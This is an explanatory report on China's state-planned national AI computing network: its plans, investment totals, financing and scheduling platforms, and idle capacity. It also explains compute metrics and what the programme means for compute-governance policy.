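# China's state investment in AI computing and what it means for compute governance

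## What AI computing capacity is and why governments try to steer it

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, defines it as specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them. Anyone can copy the other two technical inputs to a model, data and algorithms, once they are public, but somebody has to make, ship, house and power each chip.

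China is building a national network of data centres for AI. The state plans it, state telecoms companies run much of it, and the government wants mostly Chinese chips inside. The programme matters for China's AI industry, and it also bears on a policy idea called compute governance: the use of access to compute, information about it or limits on it to steer how AI develops. The first full statement of that idea came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities and institutes. (Tim Hwang had pointed to the same lever in 2018, in less detail.)

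### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010–2012. Nvidia's H100 is no longer the newest AI chip, but analysts still compare other chips to it.

A server is a single machine that holds several AI chips, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. A cluster is a set of servers connected closely enough to work on one job as a single system. A data centre is the building that houses the servers, together with its power supply and cooling. It may hold several AI clusters or none, since most large data centres contain general-purpose machines.

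An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, or 2,500 such servers. Sastry and colleagues calculate that these would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

The wiring between chips matters nearly as much as their number. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange partial results constantly, and a slow link leaves fast chips waiting. Memory can also hold chips up if it can't deliver data as fast as they can process it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development, lists both as limits on what a cluster can do. So 10,000 chips spread over twenty cities are less useful for training one model than a single 10,000-chip cluster, even though both add the same amount to a national total.

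### Counting operations

The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The abbreviations FLOP and FLOPS are easy to confuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues use FLOP for an amount of calculation, such as the total used to train a model. FLOPS is a speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster can do each second. Chinese official statistics give national capacity in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second).

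A speed also depends on how long the numbers are. In the FP16 format each number takes up 16 bits; in FP8 it takes up 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, and AI training tolerates a good deal of imprecision. The H100's peak is about 990 trillion operations per second in FP16, roughly 10^15, and about twice that in FP8. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is therefore a 10-EFLOPS cluster or a 20-EFLOPS cluster depending on the format, and a capacity figure that comes without its format could be out by a factor of two or more. (US export rules get round this with a measure called total processing performance, which takes the length of the numbers into account.)

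Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed. For example, 30,000 chips that each run at a third of the H100's peak speed count as 10,000 H100e. Some newer estimates use Nvidia's faster B300 as the unit instead. The conversion ignores memory, networking and software, so two stocks of chips with equal H100e may differ a lot in what they can train.

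With these units, the size of a training run is a matter of multiplication:

**training operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work. Elsewhere the word can mean the share of racks that are full or the share of chips that are switched on and busy, and those figures are usually not comparable. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each do 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second in total. They need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25 operations, a threshold in European law. At 30% utilisation, the same run takes about 39 days.

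The formula also gives a rough cost. Sastry and colleagues use a third-party estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took 2 × 10^25 operations. They assume 30% utilisation and a rental price of $5.60 per H100 per hour. With those inputs, the training run needs about 19 million chip-hours and costs about $105 million for computing alone.

### Training and inference

During training, a system processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular service answers questions all day for millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute goes to inference. Google put inference at 60% of its machine-learning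 energy use in 2019–2021, and Amazon put it at 90% of its workload. Both figures were already old when Sastry and colleagues used them, and they predate the chatbot boom.

Training and inference call for different hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and can then run on a cluster of a few. Chips that are too slow or too scattered for a frontier training run can still run models for customers. Developers have also learned to get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer during inference, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a second way that compute improves AI.

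Governments' ability to control an AI model depends largely on when they act. A large training run needs a large, conspicuous cluster, but the trained model is a file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and he concludes that preventing a dangerous model from being trained is far easier than controlling it later. One can accept the point about hardware without sharing the institute's aims.

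### Why compute looks governable

States want compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. In the data that Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on bigger clusters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard the research organisation updated in November, shows training compute for frontier language models rising fivefold a year, while the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold. If both rates hold, the largest training runs will take a growing share of all new chips, which favours whoever can gather the most chips in one place.

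Governments were already subsidising chip factories, building public clusters for researchers and restricting chip exports to rivals before Sastry and colleagues set out why such measures could work. They name four properties of compute that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack.

Big clusters are detectable because they draw tens of megawatts or more, fill buildings the size of several football fields, and need permits and grid connections. But operators could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture doesn't show whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting websites.

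Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Nobody can control an algorithm this way once it has circulated. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

AI computing capacity is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable way of measuring a research team's talent.

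When the paper appeared, a few companies dominated the supply chain for advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced ones and depended on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. In 2026, Barnett still describes the chain as extremely concentrated.

The paper derives three uses from these properties. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, for example through cloud companies' reports on very large customers or an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what purpose, whether by subsidising access for universities or by changing the overall pace of development. Enforcement means using compute to make developers follow rules, for instance by technically limiting how many chips can be networked together or by refusing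 compute to a developer who breaks the law. The paper's nineteen authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they warn that the same tools could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and entrench authoritarian governments.

The four properties are not equally secure, and China's programme affects them differently. Concentration could change, and Sastry and colleagues expected export controls to strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain without US involvement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases its case on only the other three properties and treats concentrated manufacturing as a narrowing window of opportunity. Within its own borders, the Chinese state can count and ration the chips in its network, perhaps more easily than most governments could. A foreign government that doesn't control the supply has to rely mainly on what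 it can detect from outside.

### The objection from algorithmic progress

The standard objection to compute governance is that the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. As researchers find better methods and data, a model that needed a giant cluster one year needs a smaller one the next, so a rule based on cluster size covers fewer and fewer of the models with that capability.

Nobody knows precisely how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. The most careful recent estimate is probably in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure the effect of extra compute alone, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe. They credited the rest of the improvement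 over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Much of that spread comes from one model family, Llama 3.1, which implies a twentyfold fall, while the two older families imply fourfold and fivefold. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Other estimates are both higher and lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. However, his main source measures the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score, and only the other three concern training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability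 with the least compute so far, and weights the levels by subjective judgement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a figure of "several times" a year, possibly ten or more, and adds that better data may account for most of the gain.

What the disagreement amounts to is easier to see in chips. If a capability takes 10,000 H100s and 29 days now, the same 29 days would later require:

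| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 6-fold | about 1,700 | about 280 |
| 60-fold | about 170 | about 3 |

At the fastest of these rates, a regulator has two years before the cluster becomes hard to find, and at the slowest it has longer. Barnett concludes that if progress continues unchecked, compute governance will eventually become infeasible, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a dangerous model.

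The table probably makes the fall look too even, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer that language models now use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes progress so far as mostly favouring large scales. If that is right, someone with a few hundred chips gains much less from new methods than the average rates suggest, and large clusters remain more important than those rates imply.

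Sastry and colleagues replied that while the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls, the compute needed to be at the frontier rises, because the leading developers apply the better methods on bigger clusters. The objection is therefore strongest against rules meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular capability, since any fixed compute limit will have to be lowered year after year. It is weaker against policies for monitoring the leading developers or preserving one country's lead, at least as long as extra compute keeps producing worthwhile gains.

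### The public bodies involved

Four Chinese bodies and one American agency do most of the planning, regulating and counting:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's central planning agency.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry, including telecoms.
- The National Data Administration, which dates from 2023 and comes under the NDRC, handles data policy and data infrastructure.
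- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research institute and publishes studies of computing capacity.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs American export controls and issued the October 2022 and October 2023 restrictions on advanced AI chips for China.

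## How the Chinese state plans and pays for the network

The national computing network arose because much of China's demand for computing comes from eastern cities, while the west has more wind and solar power. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to steer eastern demand to data centres in the west. Central agencies have since added more plans, and the programme is now part of an infrastructure drive that also includes water supply and power grids.

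### From "East Data, West Computing" to the Six Networks

The original programme was mainly about where to put data centres. The government designated eight regions as computing hubs and planned ten data-centre clusters, according to *習近平考察內蒙 拓展算力優勢*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

In October 2023, MIIT and five other central bodies, including the central bank, issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The plan called for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS. The state news agency Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts intelligent computing alone at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, far above the 2025 target.

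In January 2025, the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT issued the National Data Infrastructure Construction Guidelines. Officials at the launch projected total investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years, according to *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), a note from Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's main national policy document for 2026–2030, came out in March 2026. *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, quotes the plan's call to push ahead with East Data, West Computing and build both a multi-level system of computing facilities and a single national network. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that the plan also backs very large AI clusters,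 government purchases of computing services and the leasing of compute. He adds that five-year plans have long been high-level guidance and leave Beijing free to decide how to reach its goals.

In April 2026 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, made computing one of the "Six Networks", alongside water, new-type power grids, next-generation communications, underground city pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of the programme, explains that computing used to be a supporting facility for one industry and now counts as basic infrastructure on a level with water and electricity. China also wants the Six Networks to raise domestic demand and steady economic growth, aims that have little to do with AI. Large construction projects are a familiar way to do this.

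In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on advanced industry that again called for a national computing network. Two weeks later, a national plan for digitalisation repeated the call and added early research on computing in space, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划：加快构建全国一体化算力网，推动算力、电力、网络协同发展* (2026). On 26 November MIIT, the NDRC and the internet regulator published a plan for the communications network. It sorts computing facilities into three tiers (hub, region and edge) and provides for one national platform to monitor and schedule them, according to Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构* (2026).

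### Eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones

Officials describe the layout as "8+10+3". The eight hubs are regions, some of them covering several provinces. The 2023 action plan divides them into two groups and gives each a different task:

- **Beijing with Tianjin and Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nearby cities in Guangdong), and Chengdu with Chongqing** were to build computing facilities "in an orderly manner" to serve their regional development strategies.
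- **Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia** were to go on building clusters, but also to make better use of the facilities they had and to take on work from the east.

The ten clusters are the places inside the hubs where data centres are supposed to concentrate. Unlike a cluster of AI chips, a national data-centre cluster is a district or industrial area with many buildings and owners, and its machines do not necessarily work as a single system.

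Qingyang in Gansu and Tianfu, near Chengdu, are two of the ten. Xinhua describes a project under construction in Qingyang whose first phase will have more than 8,800 high-density racks and about 108 EFLOPS. That phase alone would slightly exceed the 2023 plan's national target for intelligent-computing capacity by 2025, though neither source gives the number format, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

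The three zones are meant to coordinate computing with electricity. Planners should decide on data centres and power supply together, so that large computing sites in the west are built alongside wind or solar bases, and smaller facilities in the east are paired with local generation and microgrids. Neither Xinhua nor Liu (2026), in *全国一体化算力网加快建设*, a report on an NDRC press conference in June, names the zones.

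The eight hubs are where the central government would like computing capacity to go, but plenty of it has gone elsewhere. Zhengzhou, in Henan province, is outside the hubs but has a core site of the national supercomputing network, with tens of thousands of Chinese accelerator cards. Xinjiang is also outside them, and Xinhua presents it alongside Inner Mongolia as a place that uses wind and solar energy to power computing.

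### How a project comes about

Beijing designates the regions and sets general conditions. Provincial and local authorities handle most individual projects, which gives them a good deal of influence over what companies build and where. Gansu, Guangxi and Jiangsu have published their own rules on matching the location of computing centres to grid construction.

Local governments also control much of what a developer needs. They grant the rights to use urban land, which the state owns, and they can offer incentives. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* gives such incentives as one reason Chinese data centres cost less.

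Under the draft plan Bloomberg describes, state telecoms companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and make sure they are connected. China Mobile is already active in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, where a 500-megawatt solar plant owned by the state power company Datang supplies a nearby computing park through four dedicated lines. A China Mobile manager told Xinhua that the location saves about 100 million yuan a year on electricity compared with the eastern coast.

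Private companies build too. Xinhua reports that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion). It doesn't say how much of that sum the companies have already spent.

The last step is to find tenants: AI developers with a model to train, manufacturers, hospitals, public agencies or small software firms. The state helps these customers too. In Yichang, in Hubei province, a community for one-person companies gives its members access to cheap computing and helps them get provincial and city subsidy vouchers. One founder there said the vouchers had cut his computing costs substantially. The Five-Year Plan also supports government purchases of computing services.

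Subsidies for users make it harder to judge whether a data centre was worth building. A centre full of customers using vouchers may be meeting a real need that small firms couldn't otherwise afford, but it may also lose those customers if the subsidies end.

### Local targets and badly placed centres

Many local governments built data centres in places that didn't suit them. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina forum that officials raced to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators. They often paid little attention to local grid capacity, the availability of renewable power, the area's readiness to use AI, or demand.

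An official who has to show growth in computing capacity can do so as soon as the machines are installed. A lack of tenants becomes obvious only later, and most of the loss is likely to fall on the operator, its lenders or the official's successor. Two neighbouring cities may also build for the same customers, because neither gets credit for capacity in the other. The country can therefore end up with too many centres in the wrong places, even if each decision makes sense for the people who make it.

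Central planners contributed to this underuse. The main objectives of the 2023 action plan include figures for capacity, network speed and storage, but none for how much of the capacity should be in use. Under the plan, the authorities are also to monitor how many racks are occupied and to examine new projects more closely in areas where the overall rate is below 50%. This was a fairly weak safeguard, because projects could still be approved after closer examination and an occupied rack can hold servers that are barely used.

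Construction is also scattered because state companies and government agencies in China have tended to keep servers on their own premises instead of renting from a cloud company. Schaefer cites CAICT data that put cloud use at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. Keeping servers in-house creates many small installations that compete for the same limited supply of AI chips, so the Five-Year Plan also calls for more use of public cloud services.

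The plan includes a short instruction on siting, to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure". Schaefer reads this as the central government taking back authority over where capacity goes, and later statements support her reading. At a meeting on 11 September 2026, the State Council called for a rational and orderly layout, according to Xinhua's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施，积极推进关键技术和装备研发应用*. On 16 October, Xi Jinping visited the computing base at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, the Chinese term for rivals wearing one another out with no benefit to anyone. Ginger River Review, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reports the warning in *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

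The central government also has better information than it had in 2023. According to Xinhua, the government's monitoring platform already covers about 70% of the country's intelligent computing resources. Planners who can see that a province's chips are idle have a stronger case for refusing it another data centre.

Other instructions, by contrast, call for building quickly. On 28 September the State Council told officials to start major projects from the Five-Year Plan and the Six Networks as early as possible, issue bonds faster and approve investments more efficiently, according to *中国国常会：研究出台稳定房地产市场储备提振内需等政策*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. At Ulanqab, Xi asked for the remaining projects to be finished on schedule. MIIT's plan for the sector calls for building information infrastructure ahead of need, which an English report in China Daily translates, perhaps too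 bluntly, as "moderate overcapacity". Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* uses the milder phrase "moderately ahead of demand" for the communications network.

A provincial official can cite these texts to justify either caution or speed. The siting instruction in the Five-Year Plan doesn't itself create a permit or a penalty, so its effect will depend on how often the NDRC blocks projects that provinces want. Blocking them is probably harder in a year when the government is also trying to raise investment.

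### Three totals that are easy to confuse

Three investment figures for the programme appeared between June and September 2026. They cover roughly the same years, and two are close in size, but they measure different things.

Bloomberg reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The sources said the plan was a draft in early discussion and its details could change. The draft called for at least 80% domestic technology and for linking the scattered facilities into one network by 2028. The $295 billion excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. If China integrates the power grid with the project, as it plans to, the total could reach at least $735 billion.

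The second comes from the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, who said on the record on 31 July that new direct investment in computing networks was expected to total 4 trillion yuan in 2026–2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Xinhua's report doesn't define direct investment, but two weeks earlier the agency's survey of the programme had used the term for spending that included AI servers, optical equipment, scheduling platforms and construction work.

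MIIT published the third on 7 September in its own five-year plan for the information and communications sector. *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports a cumulative 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure of every kind. The plan also sets targets for 5G base stations, gigabit broadband and intelligent computing (9,800 EFLOPS).

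| | 2 trillion yuan | 4 trillion yuan | 3.8 trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gave it** | Unnamed sources, in Bloomberg | NDRC spokesperson, in Xinhua | MIIT plan, in Ma |
| **What it covers** | A state-led network of data centres, without private firms' own spending | New direct investment in computing networks | All information infrastructure |
| **Period** | Five years from 2026 | 2026–2030 | To 2030 |
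| **Who pays** | Mainly the state, through sovereign debt and state funds | Mainly enterprises | Not stated |
| **In dollars** | $295 billion | $589 billion | $566 billion |
| **Dollars a year, over five years** | $59 billion | $118 billion | $113 billion |

The second and third figures can't both be right on the same definitions, because computing networks are part of information infrastructure and can't cost more than the whole. The most likely explanation is that MIIT counts investment by the telecoms sector it regulates, while the NDRC also counts servers and buildings that internet companies and others pay for. Neither report confirms this. Either way, it would be a mistake to add the two figures together or to treat the September figure as a cut from the July one.

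Discussions of this spending sometimes cite two broader figures. The NDRC estimates that investment in the Six Networks and related areas will exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, and companies owned by the central government plan to put about 2 trillion yuan into the Six Networks this year. The second figure matches Bloomberg's only by coincidence, since it covers one year instead of five and includes water, power grids and logistics.

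### Was the 2 trillion new?

A day after Bloomberg's June report, Trivium China pointed out that officials had already projected 2 trillion yuan in January 2025. Much of the coverage treated the sum as a new commitment. If officials had been expecting about that much for eighteen months, the report was weaker evidence of a sudden acceleration than it seemed.

The two figures may not refer to the same money. In January 2025 officials forecast the total investment, presumably from all sources, that building data infrastructure would generate. Bloomberg's sources described a spending plan for data centres, with most of the money coming from the state and none from companies like Alibaba. The five-year periods also start at different times. An official may have reused the 2 trillion figure in a new draft, but a matching round number is weak evidence of that. Bloomberg's report also included details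 that Trivium's note doesn't trace back to 2025, including the operators and the sources of finance.

### Government debt or company money

The accounts differ most on who will pay. Bloomberg's sources said the money would come mainly from sovereign debt, including ultra-long-term special government bonds (which typically run for more than ten years), and from state funds for strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital as a supplement. In June, nine days after Bloomberg's report, an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play the decisive role, with the commission providing coordination and guidance. Seven weeks after the report, another NDRC spokesperson said that computing development relies mainly on investment by enterprises and would leave enormous room for private capital.

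Part of the gap arises because Bloomberg's 2 trillion excludes private firms, so government money is bound to make up a larger share of it. If the draft went ahead unchanged and the NDRC's 4 trillion includes it, half of the NDRC's total would be the state-led network and half would be everything else, chiefly private companies' data centres. Both statements could be roughly true, since they refer to different totals.

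Some of the remaining difference comes from the word "enterprise". The state controls China Mobile and China Telecom, but the money they spend on data centres is still enterprise investment. If the government issues bonds and passes the proceeds to a state company, which then buys servers, one person may say that sovereign debt paid for the servers and another may call the purchase enterprise investment. So the NDRC's statement doesn't mean that private investors will provide most of the money.

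The plan may also have changed. Bloomberg said that it could, and Chinese government debt was already a worry. The NDRC has a reason to stress the opportunities for private investors, since it wants them to invest.

An official statement on the record deserves more weight than an early draft, so companies will probably provide most of the 4 trillion, but with state help. In the third quarter of 2026, the central bank's monetary policy committee listed the Six Networks as a priority for financial support for the first time. The State Council has asked for greater use of interest subsidies for investment and larger central-bank lending quotas for technology. In November, Vice-Premier He Lifeng called for more financial support for AI and the computing network, according to UDN's *陸拚資料中心建設、赴歐搶算力*. Triolo had described the start of this shift in March, when some large banks were aiming to increase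 loans to innovative companies by around 30%.

Cheap credit of this kind doesn't appear as government spending in any of the three totals. A state bank that lends to a data-centre operator below the market rate bears part of the cost, and may bear much more if the centre fails to find tenants. No published breakdown shows how the 4 trillion divides among private companies, state companies, bond proceeds and bank loans.

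### Beside American spending

Four US companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) plan to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026. Bloomberg sets that sum against the $295 billion in its own report, although one covers a single year and the other five. On a yearly basis the gap is much wider:

| Chinese figure | Dollars a year | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan (draft, state-led network) | $59 billion | 8% |
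| 4 trillion yuan (computing networks) | $118 billion | 16% |
| 3.8 trillion yuan (all information infrastructure) | $113 billion | 16% |

Even the largest of the three, which covers five years, is less than the four American companies intend to spend in one year. Trivium China uses a slightly higher American figure of $760 billion and calls the 2 trillion yuan "peanuts". It concludes that China will have to spend a lot more to spread AI through its economy.

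The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which make China's effort look smaller than it is. Labour, components and construction cost less in China, so a dollar buys more data centre there. If everything cost half as much, to take an illustrative figure, the NDRC's $118 billion a year would be worth about $236 billion at American prices, still only a third of the American sum.

Chips complicate the conversion because their prices don't follow those of labour or concrete. American companies can buy Nvidia's newest products, while the Chinese network is meant to run mainly on domestic chips. The comparison should use the price of a given amount of useful computing, including the extra chips, power and networking that a slower product requires. Training a model on Chinese chips can therefore cost more even if each chip is cheaper, so low building costs can't be assumed to carry over to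 the whole budget.

The figures also differ in what they cover. The $725 billion is the four American companies' worldwide capital expenditure, the money they put into long-lived assets, and some of Amazon's goes on warehouses and delivery. Bloomberg's figure omits Alibaba and Tencent, their nearest Chinese counterparts. The NDRC's figure is therefore the better one to use if it includes private companies, as its reference to enterprise investment suggests. Using it still means comparing a whole country with four companies, and other American firms build AI data centres too.

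Dividing 4 trillion yuan by five assumes equal spending each year, but spending on a new programme normally starts lower and rises. The American sum is what companies plan to spend in one year of very rapid growth, and nobody knows whether they will keep that up until 2030.

It would probably take an unusually favourable combination of these corrections to close a sixfold gap. China's planners can decide where a data centre goes, arrange its power and find it cheap loans, but according to the published figures they have much less money than the American companies.

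## How scattered data centres are pooled, and what pooling cannot do

China has a smaller budget and limited access to the best chips, so it has good reason to get more work out of the chips it already owns. Many of them sit in small data centres far from likely customers. The national computing network is supposed to let a customer in one province run a job on idle chips in another. Schaefer argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can achieve more here than in chipmaking, where it can do little to speed up the engineering.

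The network moves data and tasks, as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains. A job goes to wherever the chips are, and the result comes back. Officials often compare the network to a power grid, but it can't move computing power from place to place as a grid moves electricity.

### One job, from request to bill

Suppose a small software firm in Wuhan needs 64 AI chips for two days to fine-tune an open model, which means training it a little further on the firm's own documents. The procedure it would follow comes from CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a study of AI computing services.

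Data-centre operators first register their machines. Each resource gets an identifier, a little like a web address, that records its chip type, location and network path. A gateway translates between the operator's own software and the platform's.

On Hubei's provincial platform, the firm can then rent particular servers, or submit a task and say whether it cares most about cost, speed, security, network delay or green electricity. A scheduling program compares the request with the available machines and picks a data centre.

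Next, the firm's data have to get there. The platform can use SRv6, which writes a route into each data packet's header, to steer them onto a suitable link. Sending ten terabytes would take about 2.2 hours at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

The job runs on 64 chips in the same data centre. The platform has found a data centre for the job rather than combining several into one machine. The firm pays for 64 chips × 48 hours = 3,072 "card-hours", the usual unit for renting AI chips. Other services charge by the finished task or by the token, the fragment of text that language models process.

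CAICT describes start-ups in Shenzhen that used the city's platform to train models on chips in Guizhou. One of them grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

China does not yet have a single scheduling platform. MIIT's system has a national platform with regional and industry platforms beneath it. The National Data Administration has its own platform for monitoring and dispatch, with a test version at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and China Mobile and China Telecom each have a scheduler. In June 2025 Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, told a conference that "everything" would be handed to one cloud for scheduling, according to Reuters (2025). A year later the product manager of China Mobile's scheduling platform told People's Daily that it was still undecided whether the network needed a single scheduling authority and how operators would share the benefits. Until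 these questions are settled, an operator with paying customers has little reason to let someone else control its chips.

### What the official figures count

By June 2026 China had built more than 70 transmission channels between computing hubs and other key regions, and the authorities had approved 17 regional interconnection nodes, according to Xinhua. The national service platform had more than 10,000 enterprise users and over 200 providers. These figures describe different stages of pooling, most of which come before anyone runs a job.

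| Figure | What it counts | Does it show use? |
|---|---|---|
| 70+ transmission channels | Links built | No, without traffic figures |
| 17 interconnection nodes | Nodes approved | No |
| About 1,370 EFLOPS | Capacity connected to the monitoring and dispatch platform | No, only that officials can see it |
| Over 100 EFLOPS | Capacity gathered on the national platform through identifiers | No, only that it is registered |
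| 200+ providers, 2,000+ products | Sellers and their listings | No |
| 10,000+ enterprise users | Firms on the platform | Weakly, since some may never have ordered |
| 10 or so customers in Sichuan | Firms that ordered online in a pilot | Yes, on a small scale |

The third figure comes from CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm, which put total intelligent computing capacity at 1,880 EFLOPS in FP16 at the end of March. The fourth, which CAICT gave in April, is about 5% of that total. This suggests that officials can see far more capacity than customers can order through the national platform. The other 95% may still be in use, because operators also use their own chips and sell capacity directly.

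The Sichuan pilot is the clearest evidence of customers buying through a shared platform. China Mobile connected just over 0.54 EFLOPS and listed more than 20 configurations. There were about ten customers, including a logistics group. Xinhua's figures for the national platform leave out jobs run and card-hours sold, which would be better measures of success than the number of users.

Officials know that connecting data centres is only a start. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, says in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) that policy attention has moved from building facilities to whether anyone can find, schedule and use them. The government is also testing computing "supermarkets" and "banks" for small firms.

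### How much capacity is idle

Reuters gives the most detailed account of the glut that pooling is supposed to relieve. It reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 centres by mid-2025. Investors and local governments had often built centres expecting state bodies to become customers. More than 100 projects were cancelled in eighteen months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

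Four unnamed sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20–30%. This is the most broadly useful figure for 2025, but Reuters doesn't say what it measures. If 80% of a data centre's racks are full, 70% of the chips in them are assigned to jobs, and those chips run at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed, the centre as a whole runs at about 22% of its peak. So 20–30% could describe a fairly busy centre if it is a share of peak speed, but a mostly empty one if it is a share of racks.

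Even a careful operator may not know how heavily its chips are used. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page for its own research cluster shows 77.7% of available GPU time in use, but notes that the scheduling software records only which chips are assigned to a job, not whether they are busy.

Other low percentages in this debate measure different things:

- CAICT's cloud-use figures, 28% for China and about 60% for the United States, say nothing directly about how busy the chips are. They still matter for pooling, because a platform can't offer machines that their owners keep for themselves.
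- A Chinese government research centre put use at under 5% on privately held servers, according to The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024). That figure is for ordinary processors and predates most of the recent AI build-out.
- TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* relays a vendor's estimate that companies outside China use only about 5% of their GPU capacity. Vendors of efficiency software have an interest in low numbers, but idle chips are clearly not just a Chinese problem.

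The glut may have eased since 2025. The bank UBS found that utilisation at Chinese data centres was holding up in mid-2026 and that big cloud companies had placed orders into the second half of 2027, according to a news flash from GMT8 Press. But UBS was assessing the commercial data-centre market, and its preferred companies are two large operators, whose halls can be full while a small government-backed centre in a remote county has hardly any customers. The official announcements of 2026 capacity don't include a national utilisation rate, so they don't show whether the glut has eased.

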